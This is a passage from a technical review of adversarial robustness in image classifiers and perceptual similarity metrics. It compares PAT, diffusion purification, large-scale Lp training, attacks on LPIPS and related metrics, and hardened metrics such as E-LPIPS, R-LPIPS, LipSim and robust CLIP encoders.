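| L1, L2 and L-infinity together | 81.5% | 63.5 | – |
| PAT with VR | 72.5% | – | 3.3 |
| PAT | 71.6% | – | 3.0 |
| Manifold regularization | 72.1% | – | 2.5 |

The three classifiers with the highest scores on their worst attack rank fourth to sixth on average score. Perceptual training therefore does worse than Lp training with more data on a typical attack but better on the worst one. The lead on the worst attack has little practical value, because a classifier that picked one of the ten labels at random would score at least 10 on every attack, and no classifier on the leaderboard does.

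The test also favors PAT because its 20 LPIPS attacks are not unseen for the two PAT classifiers. These attacks all have budgets of 0.5 or less, and the PAT classifiers trained with a budget of 1. In the tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, LPA reduced most classifiers trained by other methods to nearly zero accuracy, so LPIPS attacks probably account for many of the other classifiers' lowest scores in this test.

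Attacks that move pixels were the hardest for all 16 classifiers. An L-infinity network with extra data had the best average score on the elastic attack, 38.5. PAT had the best score on StAdv, 50.4, but the L-infinity network beat it on the elastic attack, so PAT's advantage on warping in general is smaller than the StAdv results suggest.

The team also varied the way it trained PAT, with a budget of 0.5:

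- **Size.** ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, both on average and on unaltered images. Larger networks usually help when the test attack is the training attack, so the team suspects that they fit the training attack too closely.
- **Length of training.** More epochs raised the average score and lowered the worst one, mainly because the classifiers got worse on the elastic attack.
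- **Data.** A million generated images raised PAT's average score to 69.1, above every classifier on the leaderboard, but did not change the lowest score.

The figure of 69.1 is likely too high, because the team used faster and weaker Lp attacks in these experiments than on the leaderboard. It still suggests that PAT benefits from extra data, as Lp training does.

Later work has found the same difference between average and worst-case results with other training attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tests classifiers on 12 attacks, including the eight from ImageNet-UA. For a classifier trained on StAdv, adding a regularizer raised average accuracy over the 12 attacks from 45.3% to 51.8% and union accuracy from 1.0% to 5.2%. For a classifier trained on ReColorAdv, it raised the average from 40.7% to 49.7% and union accuracy from zero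 to 0.3%.

### Purification with diffusion models

By 2025, papers on unseen attacks commonly contrasted adversarial training with purification, which tries to remove the attack from an image before classifying it. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, reviews variation regularization alongside purifiers. The best-known purifier, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learned to remove random noise. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the image, enough to cover the attacker's changes, and then uses the model to remove the noise. The classifier needs no retraining, and the purifier doesn't depend on one kind of attack.

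Early results overstated how well diffusion-based purification works. The DiffPure paper reported 71.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked DiffPure with 200 steps of PGD, computing the gradient through the whole purification process and averaging it over 20 draws at each step because the added noise is random. Accuracy fell to 45.8%, and doubling the steps or the draws did not lower it further.

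Li and colleagues then retrained the diffusion model on L-infinity attacks to turn attacked images back into clean ones, producing ADBM. The table compares ADBM with DiffPure and with a very large network trained against L-infinity attacks on about 50 million generated images. The attack budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity, 12 in L1 and 1 in L2. The last row shows the self-bounded PAT classifier from Laidlaw and colleagues, tested at the same L-infinity and L2 budgets.

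| Defense | Unaltered | L-infinity | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity training, 50 million images | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4% | 30.2% | – | 34.9% |

Both purifiers beat PAT by wide margins in all three columns where they can be compared. Part of the gap is due to size, because the purifiers use a much larger classifier and a diffusion model. The tests also used different attacks, AutoAttack for the two adversarially trained classifiers and the 200-step attack for the purifiers. Li and colleagues found the 200-step attack stronger than AutoAttack against defenses that use randomness.

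*Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) compares a purifier with PAT on L-infinity, L2 and StAdv attacks, using the accuracies Laidlaw and colleagues published. The comparison omits ReColorAdv and LPIPS-bounded attacks, and it uses AutoAttack for the Lp bounds, which probably overstates the purifier's robustness. Li and colleagues tested purification on patches and on images from diffusion-based attacks, but only against attackers who could not compute gradients through the purifier. It is therefore still unclear how well purifiers withstand a strong LPIPS attack with full access.

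Purification makes every prediction slower, and *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes diffusion-based purifiers as too slow for real-time use. Li and colleagues considerably reduced the computation by using one denoising step instead of five, which lowered ADBM's average accuracy over the three attacks only from 53.5% to 52.8%.

### Lp training at scale

The L-infinity network in the table is more than twice as accurate as PAT on L-infinity attacks and 11 points more accurate on unaltered images. But on L2 attacks at a budget of 1, it is six points less accurate than PAT, which used a smaller network and only the ordinary training images. Scale has made L-infinity training much better against L-infinity attacks and somewhat better against others, since the smaller L-infinity network of Laidlaw and colleagues had 19.2% accuracy on the same L2 test.

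Results on the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-UA are more favorable to Lp training. Kaufmann and colleagues found that L2 training had a UA2 score of 45.8% on the original data and 51.2% with 50 million generated images. For L-infinity training, the scores were 41.5% and 51.5%. The budgets were half as large in the runs with generated images, so the data may not explain the whole gain. A method that trains on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together without generated images reached 51.1%.

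Lp classifiers trained on large amounts of data are more accurate than the published PAT classifiers on average across many attacks, and much more accurate on unaltered images. They are not more accurate on the worst attack in MultiRobustBench, where every method does badly. These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the distance, because the classifiers differ in training data and computing power. When PAT was given a million extra images, it matched or beat the Lp classifiers on average, but it was not trained on 50 million images or with a network as large as the biggest Lp ones in any of the comparisons.

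Large vision models that never trained on attacked images also do well on ImageNet-UA. DINOv2, which learned from a huge collection of unlabeled images, has the best UA2 on the full ImageNet, 27.7%, compared with 13.9% for a ResNet-50 with L2 adversarial training. PAT's 26.2% is for 100 categories, not 1,000, so it is not directly comparable, but DINOv2's result is probably more impressive because the larger set is harder.

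DINOv2 may appear robust partly because the attacks used to test it were weak. Under plain PGD with an L-infinity budget of 2/255, it kept 16.7% accuracy. When Kaufmann and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's attacks, its accuracy fell to zero. The same change lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 46.8% to 43.6%. The snow, polygon and warping attacks in ImageNet-UA also use plain PGD, so a stronger optimization method might lower DINOv2's UA2 score far more than PAT's.

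## Attacks on the perceptual metrics themselves

LPIPS computes its distance with a neural network, so a gradient attack can raise or lower that distance just as it can a classifier's loss. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019) showed in *E-LPIPS* that such attacks can produce LPIPS distances that conflict with what people plainly see.

LPIPS can assign a small distance to a visible change (a missed change), so an attacker can make that change within the bound. It can also assign a large distance to an invisible change (a false alarm), so the bound excludes an image it should contain.

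### Searching for missed changes

Take a photograph a and an unrelated photograph b. The attack looks for the image x that is closest to b in L2 while staying within a small LPIPS distance of a:

$$\min_x \; \|x-b\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(a,x) \le \epsilon$$

Kettunen and colleagues set ε to the LPIPS distance between an image and a slightly noisy copy of it. If LPIPS matched human vision, every image within ε would look about as close to the original as the noisy copy does. On 30 photographs, their attack found images within ε that were on average 16.2 times as far from the original in L2 as the noisy copy for the VGG version of LPIPS, and 15.2 times as far for the SqueezeNet version. If the noise changes a typical pixel by two levels out of 255, the attacked image differs from the original by about 32 levels.

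Two images can be far apart in L2 distance and still look alike, for example when one is a copy of the other shifted by one pixel. In this attack, however, the search pulls the image toward a different photograph, and the published examples look nothing like their sources. Kettunen and colleagues judged this by eye, without a panel of viewers.

They also found that LPIPS can miss changes even when an image isn't designed to fool it. They made ten copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and searched for the image with the smallest total squared LPIPS distance to all ten. The result looked less like the copies than their plain pixel average did.

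### Searching for false alarms

The opposite attack keeps the pixels nearly fixed and makes the LPIPS distance as large as possible:

$$\max_x \; d(a,x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x-a\|_2^2 \le \epsilon$$

The small L2 limit is a proxy for the two images looking the same. Kettunen and colleagues report the resulting LPIPS distances as multiples of the average distance between different photographs in their set. The attack reached 1.74 with SqueezeNet and 3.12 with VGG. With VGG, the distance between a photograph and its nearly unchanged copy was therefore about three times the typical distance between two different photographs.

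### Why LPIPS fails in both directions

The two-pixel example used earlier to explain PPGD shows how the failures are related. Because the features respond far more strongly to the first pixel than to the second, a large change to the second pixel adds little distance, and is a missed change if people can see it. A small change to the first pixel adds a lot of distance, and is a false alarm if they can't.

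For a real image, Kettunen and colleagues measured this unevenness by approximating the distance for a small change v:

$$d(a, a+v) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^\top H v$$

The matrix H holds the second derivatives of the distance, and its eigenvalues measure the metric's sensitivity in separate directions of pixel space. On 64 × 64 pixel images, the largest eigenvalue was on average 112 million times the smallest. This form of LPIPS grows with the square of a change's length, so a change in the least sensitive direction can be about 10,600 times as long as one in the most sensitive direction and produce the same distance. The eigenvalues also cluster near zero, so LPIPS barely increases for changes in many directions.

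Max pooling is one cause. It passes on only the largest activation in each small window, so the others can change without affecting any deeper layer.

Some unevenness in a metric's sensitivity is desirable, because people are also more sensitive to some changes than to others. But LPIPS is insensitive to some changes that people notice. How badly this affects Laidlaw and colleagues' AlexNet distance is less certain, because Kettunen and colleagues tested other networks, with learned weights that probably make LPIPS insensitive to additional changes.

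### Making a metric reverse its choice

Other metrics share this weakness with LPIPS. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested whether a small change could make a metric reverse a choice that people find easy. The BAPPS validation set has 36,344 trios, each with a reference patch and two distorted versions. They kept the 12,227 trios on which all five human judges agreed, then excluded, for each metric, those on which the metric disagreed with the judges.

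The attack alters the version closer to the reference until the metric rates it as the farther one. If s_other and s_prey are the distances from the reference to the other version and to the one under attack, the attack increases

$$J = \left(\frac{s_{other}}{s_{other}+s_{prey}} - 1\right)^2$$

Suppose the distances are 0.4 and 0.1, so the fraction is 0.8 and J is 0.04. Raising the attacked version's distance from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the fraction to 0.44, which flips the choice because it is below one half.

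Ghildyal and Liu used three attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes color values in a single step, here by up to about 6.4 levels out of 255. PGD takes up to 30 small steps and changes no color value by more than about 3.8 levels. The one-pixel attack uses only the metric's score and finds the pixel to alter by trial and error. The table shows how often each metric agreed with the judges, and how often each attack then reversed the metric's choice.

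| Metric | Agreed with people | FGSM | PGD | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 39% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3% | 87% | 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 92.4% | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 89.8% | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 27% | 21% | 67% |

The PGD attack on the AlexNet version of LPIPS changed the pixels by a root-mean-square average of 1.3 levels. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were hard to see. A human study by Laidlaw and colleagues supports this for PGD, whose changes stay below 4/255.

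The one-pixel attack is less convincing. Ghildyal and Liu call one example hardly visible. Its root-mean-square change is 1.38 levels over the whole patch. On a 64 × 64 patch, that is a change of about 88 levels in each color of the altered pixel, which would show up as a dot on a smooth background.

#### Near ties

A reversal does not always mean that the metric is at fault. An attack on L2 adds real L2 distance, so the 24% in the table only shows how many trios were nearly tied under L2. The other metrics' rates also depend on how close the two versions were before the attack, as the results of the same PGD attack on three sets of images show:

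| Metric | BAPPS, 64 × 64 | PieAPP, 256 × 256 | CLIC, 256 × 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 6% | 99.5% |
| SSIM | 54% | 37% | 100% |
| LPIPS, AlexNet | 78% | 73% | 100% |
| DISTS | 21% | 4% | 87% |

The CLIC trios come from an image compression contest, and the two compressed versions of a photograph can be very similar. The PieAPP trios have a clearer winner, because Ghildyal and Liu kept only those with a human preference above 85%. LPIPS reverses its choice on nearly three-quarters of the PieAPP trios, while L2 and DISTS rarely do. This is better evidence of a real weakness in LPIPS than its 100% reversal rate on CLIC.

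*Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2023) reports Ghildyal and Liu's finding that more accurate learned metrics are less robust than traditional ones. DISTS is an exception. It matches human judgments almost as often as LPIPS does, and PGD reverses its judgments less often than L2's on both BAPPS and PieAPP.

#### Reducing the distance

Ghildyal and Liu also ran PGD in reverse, altering the version that people found less similar so that LPIPS would rate it as closer to the reference. This worked on 59.9% of the trios for the AlexNet variant of LPIPS, with an average change of 1.27 levels. It is a mild form of missed change, because the altered version's distance to the reference need not be small enough to fit within an LPIPS budget.

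### Transfer between metrics

An attacker may not know which metric a defender uses. To test whether attacks transfer between metrics, Ghildyal and Liu attacked AlexNet LPIPS with StAdv, the attack that displaces pixels. It reversed 4,658 of the metric's 11,303 choices. They discarded the images with the largest changes and any in which they could see the change, leaving 2,726. They then tested other metrics on these images, counting reversals only among the trios that each metric had originally judged correctly. They repeated the test on the same trios with 20 steps of PGD, and with both attacks in sequence.

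| Metric | StAdv | PGD | StAdv, then PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| SSIM | 4% | 21% | 26% |
| LPIPS, VGG | 6% | 35% | 43% |
| LPIPS, SqueezeNet | 5% | 26% | 35% |
| DISTS | 6% | 24% | 33% |
| PIM-1 | 31% | 33% | 39% |
| Swin-IQA | 11% | 15% | 21% |

PIM-1 learned from consecutive video frames without human judgments, and Swin-IQA uses a transformer. Transferred attacks work much less often than direct ones. PGD aimed directly at the VGG version reversed 88% of its choices, while PGD aimed at AlexNet reversed 35% of them. PIM-1 is one of the metrics most affected by the displaced pixels, even though it tolerates small uniform shifts well.

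Transfer to other metrics nearly disappeared on the larger PieAPP images. PGD reversed AlexNet LPIPS's choice on 635 trios. The resulting images changed the VGG version's choice on 11.4% of the trios it had judged correctly, and every other metric's choice on 7% or less. A second metric would therefore catch most images built to attack one metric alone, at least when the original difference is large. It would protect less well against an attacker who knows both metrics, because one attack can raise or lower both distances at once.

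### Newer metrics and image-quality models

Metrics have become more accurate since 2018, but not much harder to attack. *BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) compared LPIPS with two newer metrics, TOPIQ and BiRQA, on BAPPS. TOPIQ, from 2024, uses high-level image content to guide its comparison of fine details. BiRQA feeds four hand-designed summaries, including an SSIM map, into a small network. The attacks could change each color value by up to 8/255. The table shows how often each metric agreed with people.

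| Metric | No attack | CW | AutoAttack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 74.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 51.1% |
| TOPIQ | 78.4% | 32.0% | 34.1% | 54.2% |
| BiRQA | 79.4% | 35.0% | 37.6% | 57.1% |

CW and AutoAttack use the metric's gradients and push the accuracy of all three metrics well below 50%, so the metrics mostly select the wrong image. Square uses only the metric's scores but still reduces all three to little better than guessing. These figures use BiRQA as it was before Gushchin and colleagues trained it to resist attack.

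AutoAttack also lowered the metrics' rank correlation with human ratings across the KADID-10k dataset, from 0.893 to 0.239 for LPIPS, from 0.938 to 0.269 for TOPIQ, and from 0.954 to 0.350 for BiRQA.

A budget of 8/255 is about twice the PGD budget in Ghildyal and Liu's study, and viewers can sometimes see changes of that size. Chistyakova, Antsiferova and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing the Robustness of Image Quality Assessment Models Through Adversarial Training*, point out that noise can lower an image's real quality even when an attack on the metric fails. Some loss of agreement with the original human ratings may therefore be justified. But it is still an error for a metric to rate an image as better after an attack adds noise to it, and Gushchin and colleagues define this kind of error as the attacker's aim.

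DreamSim has the same weakness, as Croce and colleagues note, despite its larger encoders.

Many recent attacks target no-reference models, which rate an image without an original for comparison. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) argues that the missing reference makes these models particularly vulnerable, and that developers could use attacks to climb the rankings of image-enhancement benchmarks. Chistyakova and colleagues describe several methods, including one that adds the same noise pattern to every image and another that hides the changes in textured areas. *SEGA* (2025) proposes an attack that transfers to models whose inner workings the attacker can't see.

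No-reference models score a single image, so they can't define a distance bound, but attacks on them often depend on metrics that can. One method that Chistyakova and colleagues survey uses SSIM, LPIPS or DISTS to keep its changes hard to see, so it is subject to their errors. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) evaluates its own attack with nine quality measures because single measures can disagree and an attack can exploit any of them. The nine include LPIPS, DISTS and a version of TOPIQ, so they can still be exploited, but an attack that exploits one is less likely to score well on all of them.

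### Effects on LPIPS-bounded attacks and training

If an LPIPS budget admits visibly different images, a successful attack within it may be one that anyone would notice, and robust accuracy under LPA then understates how well the classifier resists imperceptible changes. Adversarial training also requires the classifier to keep its label on these images. If people would label some of them differently, training teaches the classifier wrong answers. This may be one reason for PAT's lower accuracy on unaltered images, though adversarial training under Lp bounds also lowers it.

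PPGD is particularly exposed to changes the metric misses, because its step formula favors the directions in which the metric is least sensitive. For small changes, and when LPIPS is the squared feature distance, H is twice the matrix JᵀJ in that formula, so both matrices have the same insensitive directions. PPGD only approximates its formula, and a better solver could produce a stronger attack within the same budget by exploiting the metric more.

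False alarms weaken protection because a real attacker has no reason to stay within an LPIPS budget. The attacker can use any change that fools the classifier and escapes notice, including changes outside the budget that PAT leaves out of training. Robust accuracy under LPA then overstates the classifier's protection, since LPA doesn't test these changes either.

Raising the budget to include more nearly invisible changes would also admit more visible ones. In the experiment by Kettunen and colleagues, some nearly invisible changes had a greater VGG distance than most pairs of unrelated photographs probably do, so a budget that included those changes would also admit entirely different photographs.

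This worst case overstates the practical problem, because the search in that experiment maximized the distance and ignored the classifier. A defender needs to know how many of the invisible changes that fool the classifier also fall outside the bound. That number is likely to be highest under a self-bounded budget, which excludes the changes that most disturb the classifier's own activations. PAT may partly fix this during training, since these changes will have smaller distances as the classifier's activations become more stable.

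*R-LPIPS* tests for false alarms more directly. It maximizes the change in LPIPS features while changing each color value by at most 0.05. Nearly every image in the ImageNet-100 validation set then had an LPIPS distance above 0.5, which the paper takes from Laidlaw and colleagues as the point where people begin to notice a difference. The paper calls the changes nearly imperceptible. However, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.05 is almost 13 levels out of 255, and viewers in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed an L-infinity attack of only 8 levels 39% of the time. Some of the large LPIPS distances may therefore reflect visible changes.

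The paper then replaces LPIPS with its own hardened metric in PPGD and LPA, and attacks the PAT classifiers for CIFAR-10 within a budget of 0.5:

| Classifier | PPGD | PPGD with R-LPIPS | LPA | LPA with R-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, self-bounded | 13.1% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 26.6% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 0.2% |

This would be expected if the LPIPS bound excludes changes that the hardened metric allows. But *R-LPIPS* uses learned channel weights, so its budget of 0.5 is on a different scale and may simply allow larger changes. The paper describes the changes in the resulting images as invisible to people but shows only a few examples.

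### The reply from the human study

Defenders of LPIPS bounds can point out that viewers in Laidlaw and colleagues' study seldom noticed PPGD's changes at a budget of 0.5. Kettunen and colleagues found visible changes by searching for them, whereas PPGD and LPA search for classification errors. On this view, the LPIPS bound contains some images that look very different from the original, but these attacks rarely find them.

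This is a reasonable defense of PPGD as a test, since a test result depends on the images that the attack produces. It is a weaker defense of LPA, whose changes viewers noticed three times as often at the same budget. LPA is the stronger attack, so images with visible changes may become more common as the search improves. The argument also doesn't justify the threat model as a definition, because a claim that a classifier is robust within an LPIPS distance of 0.5 covers every image within that distance, including those that only a different search would find.

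In the human study, the average AlexNet distance closely followed average visibility, so large false alarms are probably uncommon among ordinary attacks on ImageNet-100 photographs. This is less certain for CIFAR-10, where the average ordinary attack exceeds the evaluation budget and Laidlaw and colleagues did not measure how visible the changes were.

Testing the reply directly would mean running the missed-change attack at an AlexNet distance of 0.5 on the same ImageNet-100 photographs and showing the resulting images to viewers under the same one-second conditions. Neither Kettunen and colleagues nor Laidlaw and colleagues did this.

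## Perceptual metrics built to resist attack

Since 2019, several groups have built perceptual metrics that are harder to attack than LPIPS and DreamSim. To serve as a threat model, such a metric must neither miss visible changes nor raise false alarms over invisible ones. Most published tests measure only false alarms, or whether an attack can reverse the metric's forced choices.

### Averaging over random transformations

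Kettunen and colleagues published a repair together with their attacks on LPIPS. Their metric, E-LPIPS, applies the same random transformation T to both images, computes the LPIPS distance, and averages over many transformations:

$$d_E(x,z) = \mathbb{E}_T\big[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x),T(z))\big]$$

Each transformation combines a shift of up to seven pixels, flips, a swap of the horizontal and vertical axes, a reordering of the color channels, a separate dimming of each channel, and shrinking by a factor of up to eight. A pixel change that barely affects the activations in one version of the picture usually affects them in another, so fewer changes keep the average small.

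They also replaced max pooling with average pooling, compared every convolutional layer as well as the pixel values, and randomly switched off 1% of the activations (dropout). To see which changes mattered, they added them one at a time and repeated the missed-change attack after each. The table gives the L2 distance that the attack reached, as a multiple of the distance to a slightly noisy copy.

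| Metric | L2 distance reached |
|---|---|
| LPIPS with VGG | 16.3 |
| + all layers and average pooling | 14.5 |
| + shifts, flips and axis swaps | 10.8 |
| + color changes | 6.3 |
| + several scales | 4.6 |
| + dropout (full E-LPIPS) | 3.0 |

Comparing pixel values directly lowered the figure only from 16.3 to 14.5, though it could have improved the result trivially, since the attack's success is also measured in L2. The random transformations account for most of the remaining drop.

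The false-alarm attack was also weaker against E-LPIPS. It pushed a nearly unchanged copy to 0.63 times the average distance between different photographs, down from 3.12 times under LPIPS with VGG, but that is still a serious false alarm.

Random transformations had already failed as a defense for classifiers, because attackers can average the gradient over them. Kettunen and colleagues attacked E-LPIPS the same way, and it still resisted. They suggest that an attacker only has to change a classifier's output layer, but has to control the activations in every layer to attack an LPIPS-style metric. This explains the protection against missed changes better than the protection against false alarms, because an attacker can raise the distance by disturbing only some of the activations.

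E-LPIPS matches human judgments about as well as LPIPS, scoring 69.2% on BAPPS against 68.7% for the VGG version. One evaluation takes about 10% longer than one of LPIPS, but Kettunen and colleagues recommend averaging at least 300 evaluations for a precise distance. An attacker could use one random draw per gradient step, but checking whether the final image is within the budget would take hundreds of draws.

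### Training the metric on attacked images

*R-LPIPS* applies adversarial training to the metric. It learns the channel weights w from the same human choices as LPIPS, but during training an attacker alters one of the two versions, x₀ and x₁, of each reference patch x:

$$\min_{\theta,w}\; \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \ell\big(g_\theta(d_w(x,x_0+\delta),\, d_w(x,x_1)),\, h\big)$$

Here h is the share of people who chose one of the versions, and g_θ is the small network that predicts this share from the two distances. The AlexNet that produces the activations stays fixed, so training can give less weight to channels that are easy to disturb but can't make any channel more stable.

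The gain is small in the paper's own tests. An L-infinity attack of 8/255 on one version lowered the average score across the six BAPPS test sets from 69.8% to 59.9% for LPIPS and from 69.2% to 62.4% for R-LPIPS. Croce and colleagues later used a stronger attack on the reference image, with half the budget, and R-LPIPS agreed with people on only 7.0% of the BAPPS trios. They had also enlarged the patches from 64 × 64 to 224 × 224 pixels, giving the attacker about twelve times as many values to change.

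#### Does the R-LPIPS attack break PAT?

PAT classifiers lose almost all their accuracy when PPGD and LPA use R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS as their bound, and the R-LPIPS paper concludes that these classifiers are completely vulnerable to attacks built on its metric. Both bounds were 0.5, so the comparison is fair only if 0.5 allows about the same amount of change under both metrics.

In the R-LPIPS paper's measurements, the ImageNet-100 photographs that its attack had pushed past an LPIPS distance of 0.5 had very small R-LPIPS distances. Even images altered within the same pixel limit to maximize R-LPIPS stayed well below an R-LPIPS distance of 0.5. These results suggest that an R-LPIPS budget of 0.5 includes many images that an LPIPS budget of 0.5 excludes.

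This could mean that R-LPIPS has corrected false alarms, as the paper argues, or that training made the weights smaller. Halving every channel weight would halve every distance without changing which of two versions is closer, and a budget of 0.5 would then allow everything that a budget of 1 allowed before. An attack with twice the budget would beat almost any classifier. The paper could have separated the two explanations by choosing budgets at which viewers notice the changes equally often under both metrics, but it does not do this.

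The LPA result also adds little to what Laidlaw and colleagues had reported, since ordinary LPA already fooled the best PAT classifier on 90% of images. The drop under PPGD is larger, but it has the same problem with the budgets.

### Limiting how fast the distance can change

The group behind R-LPIPS then built a metric with a guarantee. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, use a 1-Lipschitz network, meaning one whose output f never changes by more than its input does:

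$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2$$

A chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz, so designers can build the property into a network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, explains that a known Lipschitz bound provides a robustness certificate in a single forward pass. Most standard layers have some Lipschitz bound, though its value after ordinary training is unknown. The attention layers that vision transformers depend on have no such bound.

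DreamSim's encoders are transformers, so Ghazanfari and colleagues trained a new network to reproduce their embeddings on ImageNet images, a process called distillation. The network has 20 convolutional and 7 fully connected layers, all 1-Lipschitz, and its final step gives every embedding length 1. They then tuned it on the human choices in NIGHTS with the same kind of loss as DreamSim, but required a gap of 0.5 between the two distances instead of 0.05.

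Changing one image by δ provably changes its LipSim distance to any other image by at most the L2 length of δ. For small changes, the limit is tighter between an image and its own altered copy. The cosine distance between two embeddings of length 1 is half their squared straight-line distance, so it cannot exceed ‖δ‖²/2. A change of L2 length 0.5 puts the altered copy at a distance of at most 0.125 from the original.

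DreamSim has no such limit. On 500 ImageNet photographs, an attack of L2 length 1 produced altered copies at an average DreamSim distance of about 0.6 from the originals. Muthukumar and colleagues put the average distance between photographs with different labels at roughly 0.5. DreamSim can therefore place a nearly unchanged copy further from the original than a photograph with a different label. Such a copy would also fall well outside the threshold of 0.25 that separated common corruptions from changes of label.

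The LipSim guarantee prevents small changes to an image from producing large distances, but it does not rule out missed changes. A 1-Lipschitz network can give two very different images the same output, and even a network that gives every image the same embedding satisfies the condition.

#### Certified choices

The same property certifies forced choices. If the distances from the reference to the two versions differ by M, no change to the reference can reverse the choice as long as its L2 length is below

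$$R = \frac{M}{\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|_2}$$

If the distances are 0.30 and 0.20 and the embeddings of the two versions are 0.5 apart, the certified radius is (0.30 − 0.20)/0.5 = 0.2. An older general-purpose formula would certify only 0.05. The table shows the share of trios on which LipSim agrees with people and provably keeps its choice within each L2 radius.

| Dataset | No attack | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
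|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIGHTS | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| BAPPS | 74.3% | 31.2% | 15.1% | 6.8% |

These radii are tiny. The largest in the table is 0.42, while raising every value of a 224 × 224 color image by one level out of 255 changes the image by an L2 distance of 1.5. In the human study by Laidlaw and colleagues, the L2 attack with the smallest budget, 2.4, was noticed only 8% of the time. The certificates therefore cover only a small part of the changes that people can't see.

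LipSim is much more accurate under actual attacks than its certificates guarantee. With an L2 budget of 2, an attack on the reference image lowered agreement with people on NIGHTS from 85.6% to 72.2% for a more accurate version of LipSim, and from 96.2% to 0.9% for DreamSim. On unaltered images, this version of LipSim agrees with people about ten points less often than DreamSim does.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also discuss earlier certification methods that add random noise to an image many times. One of these methods, center smoothing, needs the triangle inequality. Because perceptual metrics often violate it, center smoothing must use an approximate version, which makes the guarantee very loose.

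### Retraining the large encoders

Croce and colleagues, whose work appeared at the IEEE SaTML conference in May 2025, kept the large pretrained encoders and retrained them on attacked images. They used ImageNet photographs and L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, and trained for two epochs. One of their two methods, FARE, needs no labels:

$$\min_\phi \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

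FARE trains the encoder to give an attacked picture the embedding that the original encoder gave the unaltered picture. TeCoA uses labels, turning each category name into a caption and training the encoder to keep an attacked picture's embedding close to that of the correct caption. DINO has no text encoder, so Croce and colleagues trained it only with FARE.

They tested each metric by altering the reference image, which changes both distances. They used AutoAttack's step-adjusting version of PGD for 100 steps, with changes limited to 4/255 in L-infinity or 3 in L2. The table shows how often each metric agreed with people. The CLIP versions use ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional encoder, and "tuned" means further trained with LoRA on unaltered images from NIGHTS.

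| Metric | NIGHTS | L-infinity | L2 | BAPPS | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim, three encoders | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 71.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| LipSim, gap 0.5 | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| Robust DINO, FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% | 18.2% |
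| Robust CLIP, FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% | 74.0% | 19.0% | 6.0% |
| Robust CLIP, TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% | 74.1% | 26.8% | 15.8% |
| Robust CLIP, FARE, tuned | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% | 20.1% |
| Robust CLIP, TeCoA, tuned | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% | 74.7% | 29.2% | 20.0% |

The tuned robust CLIP is within about a point of DreamSim on unaltered images and keeps most of its agreement under attack. Tuning on unaltered images also made it more robust. Croce and colleagues suspect that NIGHTS requires only a few features, and that tuning gives less weight to the fragile ones. R-LPIPS and LipSim have identical figures under attack on BAPPS, which may be a copying error.

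The robust accuracies appear reliable. Running the L-infinity attack on one of the robust CLIP models for 1,000 steps instead of 100 did not lower its accuracy, and neither did an attack that used only the metric's scores. Larger perturbation budgets eventually reduced accuracy to zero, as expected if the attack works properly.

On BAPPS, every metric gets fewer than a third of the trios right under attack, which is worse than guessing. The two versions of a BAPPS patch often differ only slightly, and people disagree about many of the pairs, so a small shift in the distances can reverse which one a metric rates as closer. Some reversals may be correct, if the noise added to the reference makes it look more like the other version. Still, BAPPS tests low-level differences similar to faint adversarial noise, and the high robust accuracies on NIGHTS don't carry over to it.

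### Whether robust encoders see more as people do

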